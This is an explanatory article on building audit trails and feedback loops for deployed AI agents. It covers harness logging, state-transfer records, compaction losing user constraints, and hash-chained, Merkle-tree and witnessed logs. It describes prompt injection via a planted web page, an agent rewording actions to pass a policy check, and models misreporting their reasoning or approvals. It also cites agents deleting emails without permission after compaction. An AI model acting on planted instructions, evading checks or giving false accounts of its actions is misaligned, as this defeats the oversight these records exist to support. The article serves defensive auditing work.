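# Audit trails and feedback loops for adjusting deployed AI agents

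## What are an agent's audit trail and feedback loop?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as files, databases, payment systems and web pages. A company that deploys an agent usually keeps some record of its actions. An audit trail is a lasting record of actions, approvals and changes, kept so that someone else can check it later. A feedback loop is the cycle in which the agent acts, and the company judges the outcome from complaints, corrections and test results and changes the agent in response.

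The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary defines an audit trail as a chronological record sufficient to reconstruct and examine the events around a security-relevant transaction, from its start to its result. Reconstructing events is harder with AI agents because their operators keep changing them, partly in response to what the record shows. If a company reviews Monday's refunds on Friday, it may already be running a different version of the agent that issued them.

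### The model and its harness

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (Pan, Zou and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a learned function from a context to an output. Such a function cannot look up an order or send a payment by itself. The harness, which is the code around the model, carries out these actions by running tool calls. It also assembles the prompt and reads and writes the agent's memory. The textbook-style *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness.

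In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026) describes what the harness of the company's coding agent, Codex, does between model calls. The harness first builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the agent's permissions and surroundings, and the user's message, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a command. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the request and its result to the prompt, and queries the model again. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model produces a message for the user and the turn ends.

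Codex resends the conversation with each call, so at any step the model has only what the harness put into the prompt. Long conversations eventually outgrow the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle in one call. Past a set threshold, the harness therefore replaces the history with a shorter list of items, one of which is encrypted. After that, a full transcript still shows someone investigating a mistake what happened, but not what was in the model's prompt when it acted.

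### What can change after release

In a hypothetical example with illustrative figures, an online shop's customer-service agent decides refunds. The agent takes 100,000 recorded actions a day, counting each order lookup, message or payment as one action.

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) divides the changeable parts of an agent into the model, memory, tools and workflow, and *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) uses the same four categories. Both papers discuss agents that change themselves, but operators change the same parts by hand. It helps to list the prompt separately in an audit because it is often the easiest part to edit.

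| Part | What changes | Illustrative change to the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's learned parameters, through further training | The shop trains the model on past refund decisions |
| Prompt and rules | The written instructions that the harness sends with each call | Refunds above €200 now need a person's approval |
| Memory | Facts, preferences and lessons stored from earlier sessions | The agent saves a note that a customer prefers store credit |
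| Tools | The functions the model can call, and what they return | The payment lookup starts to list gift cards |
| Orchestration code | The order of steps, retries, stopping rules and handling of long conversations | The harness drops older messages after an hour's silence |

An update is a proposed or adopted change to any of these parts. Only updates to the part in the first row change the model's weights. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) also distinguishes training a model further from configuring a fixed one, and calls for prompts, tool definitions and safety policies to carry version numbers, as trained models do.

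Memory fits this scheme least well because it changes during ordinary work, without anyone having to release anything. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out that a stored preference can silently set the defaults for a later tool call. One of their examples is a support agent that carries a case across many sessions. Two copies of such an agent with identical weights and prompts can treat the same request differently because their stored notes differ.

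Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers a well-documented case of behaviour that changed without any change to the weights. In the spring of 2026 users complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes:

- On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long thinking made the interface appear frozen. It reversed this on April 7.
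- On March 26 it released code meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had sat idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn as well, so the agent carried on working with less and less of its earlier reasoning in the prompt. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.
- On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt that capped text between tool calls at 25 words and most final answers at 100. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

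The third change went out alongside a new model, Opus 4.7, but the same evaluation also fell by 3% on the older Opus 4.6, which suggests the prompt caused the drop. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) likewise concluded that the fault lay in the harness. The diagnosis is Anthropic's own, but there is some outside evidence of the symptoms. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first. InfoQ adds that Anthropic's account does not confirm all of her claims.

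### Trace, monitor and audit trail

A trace is the ordered record of the steps of one run. Developers read it, usually soon afterwards, to find out why something broke. A monitor is a program or model that reads an agent's actions and flags suspect ones for whoever is on duty and can still step in. The reader of an audit trail may be an auditor, regulator or complaints handler who had no part in building the agent and reads the trail months later.

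The same event can feed a trace, a monitor and an audit trail. When the refund agent pays out €80, the trace records the tool call and its result, and a monitor compares the amount with a limit. The audit trail must include the payment, the version of the refund rules then in force and the name of whoever approved that version.

Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hypothetical bank whose chatbot answers mortgage questions. Months after release, a customer complains that the chatbot steered him to an unsuitable product. A transcript would show what the chatbot told him, but reviewers also have to establish which trained version was live, which prompt templates and settings applied, who approved the release and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. In many organisations, they write, this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and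 email threads. Their definition of an audit trail therefore gives approvals and waivers the same status as technical events.

Published work on agents describes traces far more often than ways to recover from a wrong action or challenge one. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) coded 63 public papers and documents about agent systems. Monitoring or traces were clearly present in 37, a means of recovering from a wrong action in 2, and a route for an affected person to challenge an action in 1. One person did the coding, and the sample favoured documents rich in technical detail, so the counts reflect what authors choose to describe and cannot show which controls companies run in private. The pattern is still plausible, since a developer needs a trace to get an agent working but can ship it without a means of recovery or challenge.

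The vocabulary is not yet settled. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) uses "trace" for a causal path linking prompts, tool calls and policy decisions, which an analyst assembles from audit records. That is nearly the reverse of the usage here. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) treats the confusion as a hazard. One of the seven threats it lists is "audit opacity", in which a company mistakes its unstructured logs for an audit record and then cannot work out what its agent did or on whose authority.

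### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts with the example of an agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. The company has to find out what happened, whether it broke a policy, and who or what was responsible.

They distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability, the goal, means that an auditor can determine whether the system complied and assign responsibility if it did not. Auditability is the system's property of producing and preserving enough trustworthy evidence for that, and they divide it into five dimensions. Auditing is the process of working through the evidence to a verdict. Their central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable. Suppose the shop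 requires a person's approval for refunds above €200, but its records have no field for approvals. However many refunds are logged, an auditor can't tell from those records whether the agent kept to the rule.

Nian and colleagues accept that blocking bad actions before they happen matters, but a company still needs an audit trail because a blocked action needs an explanation and a permitted one can turn out wrong. A more serious difficulty is that auditability may be necessary for accountability yet fall well short of it. Shi and DiFranzo take accountability to mean answering to a forum that can question, judge and require correction, and a log can only serve as evidence there. The two papers partly mean different things by accountability. For Nian and colleagues, the matter can end with a sound verdict, while Shi and DiFranzo also require that somebody be able to get the mistake corrected,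 so a company with flawless records but no way to handle complaints would not meet their standard.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists auditability among its principles for agents. It makes developers responsible for building the logging, and the companies that deploy an agent responsible for configuring the logging, protecting the logs and monitoring them. When several agents work together, the operator of the layer that coordinates them has to keep their records consistent.

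### One turn of the loop

None of these records changes an agent by itself. *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026) notes that tools for collecting traces and metrics provide data for later inspection but do not influence the agent while it runs. A person or program has to use the records to change the agent. This loop has seven steps: act, record, judge, propose an update, test it, adopt it, and record the adoption. The following example takes the refund agent through the loop once, using illustrative figures.

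A customer returns a €120 coffee machine that she bought with €80 on a card and €40 on a gift card. The agent calls the payment lookup, which lists only card payments, so it refunds €80 and tells her that the refund is complete. The harness records each call as the agent makes it, with its inputs and result, and notes that rule set 41 was in force. Every later step depends on this record, because nobody can later add a detail that the harness did not capture.

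Two days later the customer complains that €40 is missing. Her complaint is a feedback signal, meaning any sign of how well an action went. Without it, the case would look like a success because the refund was paid and the conversation was closed. The complaint does not explain the error, so a staff member looks up the order in the record and sees that the agent never checked the gift-card ledger.

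The shop uses the diagnosis to decide what to change. It could change the lookup tool so that it lists gift cards, or write a rule telling the agent to check the gift-card ledger and return each amount to its source. The shop drafts the rule because that is quicker, but the update is still only a proposal.

The shop then tests the proposal away from customers. It replays 200 stored orders with split payments, along with 500 protected cases, which are tasks the agent already handles well, to check whether the update has broken anything. The first draft corrects 190 of the split payments but stalls 12 of the protected refunds, because the agent now waits for a gift-card entry that does not exist. Staff reword the rule and rerun the test, and all 700 cases come out right. This kind of test, which is run outside the agent and which an update must pass before it becomes permanent, is called an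 admission gate.

A manager reviews the test results and approves rule set 42. The harness applies it to 5% of conversations for two days and then to all of them. The shop then records the time of adoption, the manager's name, the complaint that prompted the change, the test results and the version that rule set 42 replaced. An auditor who later finds two similar orders with different refunds can use this record to see that the rules changed between them, instead of concluding that the agent was erratic.

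The new rule doesn't repay the customer's €40, so the shop has to do that separately. It also doesn't repay others who lost money the same way and never complained. The shop can find those people only by searching the record for split payments refunded before rule set 42.

People did most of the work in this example, but *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) automates much of it. After each turn, a service scores the new traces and posts a notice if a score is bad enough. The agent can then pick up the notice, inspect the flagged trace and write a rule for itself. The rule is added provisionally to the agent's rule set, and a separate evidence gate checks it in the background to avoid delaying the work. This means a rule can be added before the check is finished, whereas the shop tested its rule before using it with customers.

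### A growing record of a changing system

At 100,000 actions a day, the refund agent would take less than two and a half days to produce as many actions as Laurenzo analysed. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each action and read for seven hours a day would get through 840, so the shop would need about 120 reviewers to keep up (the shop's figures are illustrative). In practice, programs and models will do nearly all of the reading and pick out what people see. Recording more detail makes any single action easier to reconstruct but leaves a longer record to search. Shi and DiFranzo add that richer logs expose more of customers' and workers' private data to people who don't need it.

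The agent also keeps changing while the record is being kept. If the shop adopted three updates a week, again an illustrative figure, a year's record would cover more than 150 versions of the agent, not counting changes to its memory. Anthropic found it hard to untangle the effects of only three changes. Each had reached a different share of users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. The early complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in user feedback, and neither Anthropic's internal use of the product nor its tests reproduced the problems at first.

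## What must be recorded to reconstruct what an agent did?

Nian and colleagues derive their five dimensions of auditability from the verdict an audit must reach. They write this verdict as five items, (s, c, ν, r, σ), which stand for the action, its context, the finding on compliance, the responsible party and the protection of the record. Each dimension supplies one item, so if a dimension fails, either the verdict is incomplete or the auditor has no good reason to trust it.

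| Dimension | Auditor's question | Main metric |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and share of the necessary details recorded for each |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases, such as retries, approvals and handoffs, that the record covers |
| Policy checkability | Can the auditor decide whether the agent complied? | Share of rules that the record is sufficient to decide |
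| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain from the component that acted back to whoever started the task |
| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | A four-level scale, from no protection to digitally signed records |

Action recoverability needs two metrics because a log can list every action and still omit much of what an auditor needs. Suppose the shop logs all 1,000 refunds it pays in a day, and an auditor needs five details to reconstruct each one: the order, amount, payment method, recipient and time. If the log records only the order and time, it covers 100% of the actions but only 40% of the details.

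Lifecycle coverage matters because the same final action can have different histories. Nian and colleagues extend their example of the agent that emailed customer data by supposing that a policy check blocked its first attempt and a person approved the second. If the record omits these steps, an auditor can't distinguish a clean run from one in which the agent reworded its message to get past the check. If the record shows no approval, there may have been none, or the harness may have failed to log it. Explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might resolve this ambiguity, but Nian and colleagues treat it as an open problem.

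Responsibility is hardest to trace when agents delegate. If one agent hands a task to another, which calls an outside service through a third-party add-on, a log may contain only the final call. The auditor then knows which component acted but not who set the task or chose the add-on.

The framework is still largely untested as a whole. Nian and colleagues haven't audited a deployed system on all five dimensions, and their supporting experiments use tools they built themselves. They also offer no guidance on where to set the threshold for each metric, which is left to the company.

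### A missing field can make a rule uncheckable

Nian and colleagues limit policy checkability to structural rules, which a program can check from recorded fields. These include "refunds above €200 need prior approval" but not "treat customers fairly." A check can find that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the record is insufficient to decide.

They show in Proposition 1 that a rule is undecidable from the record of a run if any field it needs is missing from the records of every step that could supply it. The proof is short, because deciding the rule requires every one of those fields. They call it "not a deep result", but it matters in practice because the condition doesn't depend on how many events the harness logs.

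The shop's missing approval field is an example of this. For the refund rule, F contains the amount, the time of payment, the approval and the time of the approval. Suppose the agent pays 250 refunds above €200 on Monday, all with a manager's approval, and another 250 on Tuesday with none. Without the field, the records for the two days look the same, and no analysis can show on which day the agent broke the rule. Adding the field would make it possible to check the rule, as long as each approval is tied to a particular refund.

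The shop can't fill this gap later. Nian and colleagues point out that no later analysis can recover a field that was never recorded and left no trace elsewhere. They could, however, attribute 82–87% of the tokens (short units of text) to the right agent without ordinary logs, by embedding statistical signals in the text as agents wrote it. This method must be set up before the run, and it can't restore a missing approval.

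Existing test data have the same problem. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) examined three public collections of recorded agent runs made for safety and security research. In one of them, AgentDojo, planted instructions try to hijack an agent, and none of the 6,899 runs contained an approval. None of the three collections had real timestamps, so they can't be used to check anything that depends on elapsed time, such as whether a customer's consent was less than 24 hours old.

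The researchers applied five rules that required approval before actions such as payments and deletions. When the record showed no approval, they assumed nobody had given it, so on AgentDojo the rules flagged every action of a risky type. The rules fired on 70.1% of successful attacks, but also on 29.3% of 123 harmless runs. If the researchers had assumed that every action had approval, the rules would never have fired.

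Each AgentDojo run has only one user message, at the start, so the user has no chance to approve anything the agent proposes, and better logging would not have helped. Kekatos and colleagues looked at 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a set of airline and retail tasks in which the agent must get the user's confirmation before changing anything. In 52.5% of the runs, the user gave explicit permission before the change. Like AgentDojo, τ-bench has no dedicated approval tool, so this permission was in the ordinary text of the conversation. The shop would therefore need both a point in its workflow where a person can approve a refund and a field that stores the result.

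Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for every event: the time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval ID, session ID, the state before the event, the state after it, and a trust-level label. The harness has all of these when it makes a tool call, so recording them takes little extra work.

### Recording what reaches the model

With those twelve fields, the shop could establish that its agent paid a €450 refund without approval. It might still not know why. The agent may have read something misleading a week earlier, or an instruction may have disappeared from its prompt. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, therefore propose that the harness write a record whenever it moves information from one place to another. They distinguish four places, which they call stores:

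- The working context is the current prompt, together with the computations that the server has cached for it.
- The session history is the full transcript of one run, kept outside the prompt.
- Persistent memory holds notes that carry over between runs.
- The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as orders, payments, files or web pages.

Approvals and the audit log belong in a separate store that the agent can't modify. Information can move between the four stores or to another agent in eight ways.

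| Transfer | What happens | What the harness records |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A tool result or web page enters the prompt | Its source, trust and sensitivity labels, and the call that produced it |
| Context assembly | Rules, tool descriptions and stored notes enter the prompt | A fingerprint of each item, and which notes the harness admitted |
| Compaction | A summary or placeholder replaces older turns | Which identifiers and user constraints it kept or dropped |
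| Memory write | The agent stores a note for later runs | The note's sources, who wrote it, and the result of any check |
| Consolidation | The harness merges stored notes | The source notes, how much authority they carry, and which are out of date |
| Action | The agent changes something in the environment | The tool, its arguments, the content behind the call, and the approval |
| Rollback | The harness restores an earlier state | Which copies it restored, and which effects had already happened |
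| Delegation | The agent passes work to another agent | The task, the permissions passed on, and the result returned |

At context assembly, the record captures the changing system described earlier. The fingerprints identify which rules, tool descriptions and notes the model received before a particular action. A version number for the whole agent could miss a note the agent had saved that morning.

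A transfer can fail by letting in content that nobody has checked, such as an instruction hidden in a web page. It can also restore only part of an earlier state, or lose information, sometimes subtly, when it rewrites content. Suppose a customer claims that a manager promised her a refund, and consolidation turns this into a note that she is entitled to one, with no record that the claim came from her. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test of 49 combinations of memory system and model. In 48 of them, stored claims lost the limits on their use in this way.

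All eight transfers use a common record, with six groups of fields:

1. The type of transfer, step, session and time, and a hash (a short fingerprint) of the previous record.
2. The component that acted, the person or organisation responsible, the permission in force, the approval ID and how many times the agent has used that approval.
3. Identifiers, hashes and labels for the content that went in.
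4. The same details for the content that came out, with pointers to any full text stored elsewhere.
5. The checks that the harness ran, their results, the user constraints in force and any details specific to the transfer.
6. For actions and rollbacks, identifiers for saved copies of the environment, transcript and memory, linked to the server's session and cache.

The count of uses in the second group reveals when an approval has been used more than once, which an approval ID alone would not show. For example, an agent that crashes after paying a refund may use the same approval to pay again when it resumes. The third and fourth groups link the records, because the output of one transfer becomes the input of another, and an auditor can follow these links backwards from an action.

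Most of the checks need no model. Ordinary code can compare hashes, look for an order number in a summary, or confirm that a second agent received no more permissions than the first had. Checking whether a summary kept a user's instruction does need a model, because the summary may word it differently. Shah and Kathrotia measured median delays of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds for seven of the transfers and 81.6 microseconds for compaction, with records averaging about half a kilobyte. Those times exclude checks that call a model, which are much slower.

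### How compaction loses instructions

Shah and Kathrotia report that compaction kept only 17% of user constraints on average. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) obtained this figure in *Lost in Context Compaction* by inserting instructions into long conversations, shortening the conversations with various methods, and having another model judge whether each instruction was still present in meaning. A typical instruction was not to delete any emails until the user confirmed. The researchers used 15 such instructions and 50 long contexts for each of three settings: chat, tool use and web research. Most contexts were about 100,000 tokens long before shortening.

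Results varied so widely that 17% is a poor guide to any particular agent. Two methods that don't use a large language model, one of which keeps only the five most recent turns, retained almost nothing. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, tested on longer contexts, ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the setting. Retention was higher with shorter contexts, reaching about 90% in one setting at 10,000 tokens. Repeating an instruction or placing it near the end usually helped too.

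The researchers chose the wording and position of those instructions themselves, so they also tested 126 constraints that occurred naturally in software tasks. No method retained more than 28.6% of them. This result is better evidence that the loss isn't an artefact of the test, though it covers only coding agents.

In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction, they prompted it to continue without giving permission, and it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. Losing the instruction made a violation much more likely. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the compaction summary had lost the instruction, and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it.

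An auditor who had only the full transcript, which still contains the user's instruction, would mistake most of these deletions for disobedience. The harness can prevent this mistake by recording the constraints before and after each compaction. It can also help preserve the constraints. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and keep a separate list of constraints, then added that list to the summary. This preserved over 90% of the inserted instructions in all three settings.

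### Tracing a failure backwards

Shah and Kathrotia show how their records fit together with a chain of five failures. Applied to the shop, with invented details, the chain goes like this:

1. A member of staff tells the agent to ask her before refunding goods from a particular seller from now on. The agent then reads the seller's web page, which contains a planted instruction that these refunds need no confirmation.
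2. The page is so long that the harness compacts the context, and the summary drops her instruction.
3. The agent saves the page's claim as a note in its memory.
4. In a later session, the harness loads the note into the prompt, and the agent pays a €450 refund without asking.
5. The shop restores the agent's files and memory from an earlier copy, but the server running the model keeps its cached state from the session.

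The auditor starts with the payment. Its action record lists the identifiers of the content behind the call, including the stored note. The context-assembly record shows when the harness loaded the note, and the memory-write record lists the web page as its source. The observation record had already labelled that page as untrusted. The compaction record lists the staff member's instruction before the summary but not after it. The rollback record has no new cache identifier, so the shop knows that state from the session may remain on the server.

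A log of tool calls alone would show that the agent read a page and, in another session, paid a refund, but it would not link the two events. It would also not show that an instruction had disappeared between them, because compaction isn't a tool call.

### What current formats record

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives software from different makers a common format for traces. A trace is made up of spans, each a timed record of one operation. The project's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* cover creating and invoking an agent, running a workflow and executing a tool, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* cover individual calls to a model. Both documents are marked "Development", so their field names may still change.

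According to the database company Greptime (2026), every release from version 1.37 to 1.41 changed the conventions for generative AI, and version 1.37 replaced the field that names the model's provider. A company that keeps traces for years may have to search for the provider under two field names. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, notes that recording the text of prompts and responses is off by default because the text often contains personal data. A company that never turned it on would know that its agent called a model, but not what the model received.

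*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) describes a format designed for auditing. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires after six months. Sharif submitted it as an individual to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and the IETF has not adopted it. Sharif issued a revised version in August 2026.

The original version, from March, requires eleven fields in every record: an identifier, the time, the agent's identity and version, the session, the type and details of the action, its outcome, a trust level, and two links to the previous record. There is no required field for approval, but one optional field covers cases where a person intervened in or overrode the agent's action, and another names the policy behind a decision. For a tool call, the record contains only a hash of the arguments. An auditor who has the original arguments can confirm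 that they match, but can't recover the amount from the hash.

The shop could therefore comply with every mandatory requirement of the March version and still be unable to show whether it followed its €200 rule. The amount would be unreadable in the trail, and the approval might be missing. The draft allows a company to keep the original data in a separate, access-controlled system linked to each record. To check the rule, the shop would need such a system and a record of approvals.

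| | OpenTelemetry conventions | Agent Audit Trail, March 2026 | State-transfer record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In development | Individual draft | Research design |
| Approval | No durable approval record | No required field | Approval ID and number of uses |
| Contents of the prompt | Text optional | Optional hash of the input | Hashes, with full text stored separately where needed |
| Compaction | No record of lost constraints | No event type for it | Constraints before and after |

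The table's entries for OpenTelemetry's gaps follow Shah and Kathrotia's comparison. Companies can add their own fields to OpenTelemetry's spans, and Shah and Kathrotia suggest sending their state-transfer records through existing tracing systems, so a company could use both.

In the IETF draft AGTP-LOG, the platform that runs the log signs each entry, whereas Sharif's optional signature uses the agent's own key. Another IETF draft calls for records that link the user's intent to the delegation, authorization and execution that followed. No common standard yet defines what an agent's audit trail must contain.

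### How well does the fuller record work?

Shah and Kathrotia built a Python version of their system and tested it on 240 multi-step runs. Half were harmless, and the other half contained six types of fault, with 20 runs for each: planted instructions with a false source, constraints lost in compaction, stored claims that gained undue authority, reused approvals, incomplete rollbacks, and second agents that exceeded their permissions or mishandled untrusted content.

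With the full record, the researchers identified the exact faulty step in 98.3% of the 120 faulty runs, compared with 10.8% using OpenTelemetry-style spans and 16.7% using a log of tool calls. The full record led to no false alarms on the harmless runs, while the OpenTelemetry-style spans led to false alarms on 35% of them, partly because the spans couldn't show that sensitive actions had approval. Using only checks that need no model, the researchers still located 91.7% of the faults. They missed those in which a summary had reworded a constraint and changed its meaning without dropping any identifier.

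They then removed groups of fields to see which ones mattered:

- Without the links between inputs and outputs, they found the faulty step in 48.3% of cases.
- Without the permissions and the links to server state, they found it in 65.0%.
- Without the comparisons before and after a rewrite, they found it in 83.3%.

In terms of runs, the full record located 118 faults. Removing each of the three groups of fields left 60, 40 and 18 of them unlocated. These losses also add up to 118, which suggests that each fault depended on just one group. Real failures may instead leave several partial clues or none.

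Shah and Kathrotia chose both the faults and the fields, so a high score was likely. For example, they planted reused approvals and had designed a field that counts how often the agent uses each approval. The comparison with OpenTelemetry also favours their record, since several of the faults occur in transfers that OpenTelemetry's spans don't describe. The test does show that the fields are enough to locate these six kinds of fault, and that a tool-call log is not. It doesn't measure how often such faults occur in practice, or how the record would perform on a fault nobody had anticipated. They acknowledge that they still need to test the system with live models in production.

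### Why an agent's explanation is weaker evidence

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and a user can ask for an explanation afterwards, but either account may be wrong. Shah and Kathrotia assume that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted, so they have the harness write every record. They don't measure how often models misreport, but the precaution makes sense even if misreporting is rare.

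An agent's explanation comes from the same model whose conduct is in question. The refund agent can write that a manager approved a payment whether or not the approval exists. An approval recorded by the harness doesn't rely on the model's account, because the harness can copy the approval's ID directly from the system in which the manager gave it. In the earlier coffee-machine refund, the agent told the customer that her refund was complete, but the record of its calls showed that it had never checked the gift-card ledger.

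Explanations given later are even weaker evidence. By the time an auditor asks about Monday's refund, compaction may have removed what the agent read, and the shop may have changed its rules or model. The agent answering could be a different version with a different prompt, giving a plausible account of a decision it didn't make.

The shop should still keep the original reasoning, since it can help an auditor decide where to look. If the agent wrote that a certain seller's goods needed no confirmation, an auditor could search its memory for the source of that belief. The Agent Audit Trail has an optional field for a hash of the reasoning. The hash could help confirm that nobody had altered the text, but it wouldn't show that the reasoning was true, and an auditor would still need the text itself.

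Harness records can show that the misleading note was in the prompt when the agent paid the refund, but not that the note caused the payment. To test that, the shop could run the same case repeatedly with and without the note. A harness can also have bugs, as Claude Code's did in March 2026, and Shah and Kathrotia's design assumes that nobody has compromised the harness. For important actions, the shop can compare the harness's record with an outside record, such as the payment provider's statement.

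## How can a record be made tamper-evident, and what does that prove?

A payment provider's statement can confirm what the refund agent paid, but most of the agent's record, including the approvals, the rules in force and the notes the agent read, exists only in the shop's own systems. Before relying on that record, an auditor needs to know whether anyone has altered it since the harness wrote it. Making a record tamper-evident allows the auditor to detect such changes but doesn't prevent them.

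### Chaining records with hashes

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 32 bytes. The same data always give the same hash, but changing a single character gives a very different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash can serve as a fingerprint of the data.

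Giving each record its own separate hash would offer little protection, because anyone who edited a record could also replace its hash. A hash chain links the records by including the previous hash in each calculation:

hᵢ = H(recordᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

H is the hash function, hᵢ is the hash stored with record i, and h₀ is a fixed starting value, such as a row of zeros.

Suppose the refund agent looks up an order, pays €450 without approval and tells the customer. An employee later changes the amount in the record to €150, so that the payment seems to fall below the €200 limit. The hashes in this table are invented and only four characters long.

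| Record | Original hash | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the order | 3fa1 | 3fa1 |
| 2. Pay €450 (edited to €150) | 9c07 | e25d |
| 3. Tell the customer | 51be | 0a94 |

If the employee changes only the amount, the auditor recomputes the second hash as e25d but finds 9c07 in the file. The employee could store e25d instead, but then the third hash would be wrong, because the harness calculated it from 9c07. Replacing the third hash too would make the chain consistent again, and only someone who had kept the original final hash, 51be, could then detect the edit. Rebuilding even a long chain is quick, so the hashes protect the record only if somebody else holds one of them.

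Deleting records from the end of the chain is easier still, because no later hash depends on them. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a design for agents that work across organisations. In a short test, its checks detected changed fields and forged signatures but missed entries deleted from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

### Proving that one record belongs to the log

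To check one refund against a trusted final hash, an auditor has to process every later record in the chain. A Merkle tree makes this check much faster. The usual model is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. Website owners can search these logs for certificates they never requested.

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define the tree by hashing each record and then hashing the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. With four records, the calculation is:

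- The hashes of the four records are a, b, c and d.
- The next level has two hashes, g = H(a, b) and h = H(c, d).
- The root is H(g, h).

To prove that the third record is in the tree, the shop gives the auditor that record and two hashes, d and g. The auditor hashes the record to get c, combines c with d to get h, and combines g with h to get the root. If the result matches a root that the auditor already trusts, the record is in the tree. The auditor doesn't need to see the other three customers' records.

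Doubling the number of records adds one level to the tree, and so one hash to the proof. A proof for n records needs about log₂(n) hashes, which is 17 for the shop's 100,000 daily records and 20 for a million. At 32 bytes each, 20 hashes are 640 bytes. *Right to History* (2026), which applies this kind of log to agents, cites a result by Crosby and Wallach that a log of 80 million events needs about 3 kilobytes of proof.

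The specification also has the log add one prefix before hashing a record and a different one before hashing a pair, so that nobody can pass off a hash from inside the tree as a record. This simplified example leaves out the prefixes.

A similar proof can show that a log has only grown. If the log had four records yesterday and has seven today, yesterday's root forms the left half of today's tree, so the auditor needs only one more hash, for the right half, to confirm that the first four records are unchanged. For a log of n records, the proof takes at most about log₂(n) + 1 hashes, or 21 for a million records.

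### Signatures and witnesses

A digital signature shows who vouches for a piece of data. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Because the final hash depends on every earlier record, signing that one hash covers the whole log. Nian and colleagues rank signed records above records that are only hash-chained because a third party can verify them without relying on the original system. But if the shop holds the private key, it can rewrite the log and sign it again, and so can an intruder who steals the key.

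Cryptographers first worked on protecting logs from intruders. In 1997 Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee introduced forward integrity, which protects entries made before a break-in. The computer that keeps the log regularly derives a new key from the current one, using a function that nobody can reverse, and then erases the old key. An intruder who breaks in on Friday finds only Friday's key and can't forge Monday's entries. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) described a method that needs little computation and also stops the intruder from reading earlier entries. This approach protects less against the organization that runs the log, which could have saved a copy of the first key.

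To detect tampering by the shop itself, a log needs a witness, a party outside the shop's control that periodically stores a checkpoint of the log. The checkpoint can be very small. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes an open-source logging package of the same name, in which the witness stores only the number of records and the latest hash.

Suppose the witness stores a count of 52,310 and the hash 51be at noon. That evening, the shop deletes a refund from the morning and rebuilds its chain. When an auditor recomputes the hash at position 52,310, the result no longer matches 51be. The auditor uses the count to find the position to check, and can also use it to detect a log with fewer records than it had at noon. The shop can still rewrite anything added since the last checkpoint, which would be about 70 records at the shop's usual rate if checkpoints were a minute apart.

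A dishonest shop could also keep two versions of its log and show one to the auditor and the other to a customer. Each version would pass every check on its own. Laurie and colleagues warn that a certificate log could do the same, and their specification leaves the defence to others. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for sealing the records of agent runs, has independent witnesses sign each checkpoint before a client accepts it. To show two versions, the shop would have to persuade the witnesses to sign conflicting checkpoints. In IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a similar approach for website certificates, outside parties check each log, add their own signatures and can keep a full copy.

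### Events that nobody wrote down

An outside witness can show that the shop deleted nothing from a log after sending a checkpoint, but it can't show that the harness had recorded everything up to then. PyPI's *halo record*, the Python software index's page for the Halo-record package, therefore claims too much when it presents a witness as the way to prove that a log is complete.

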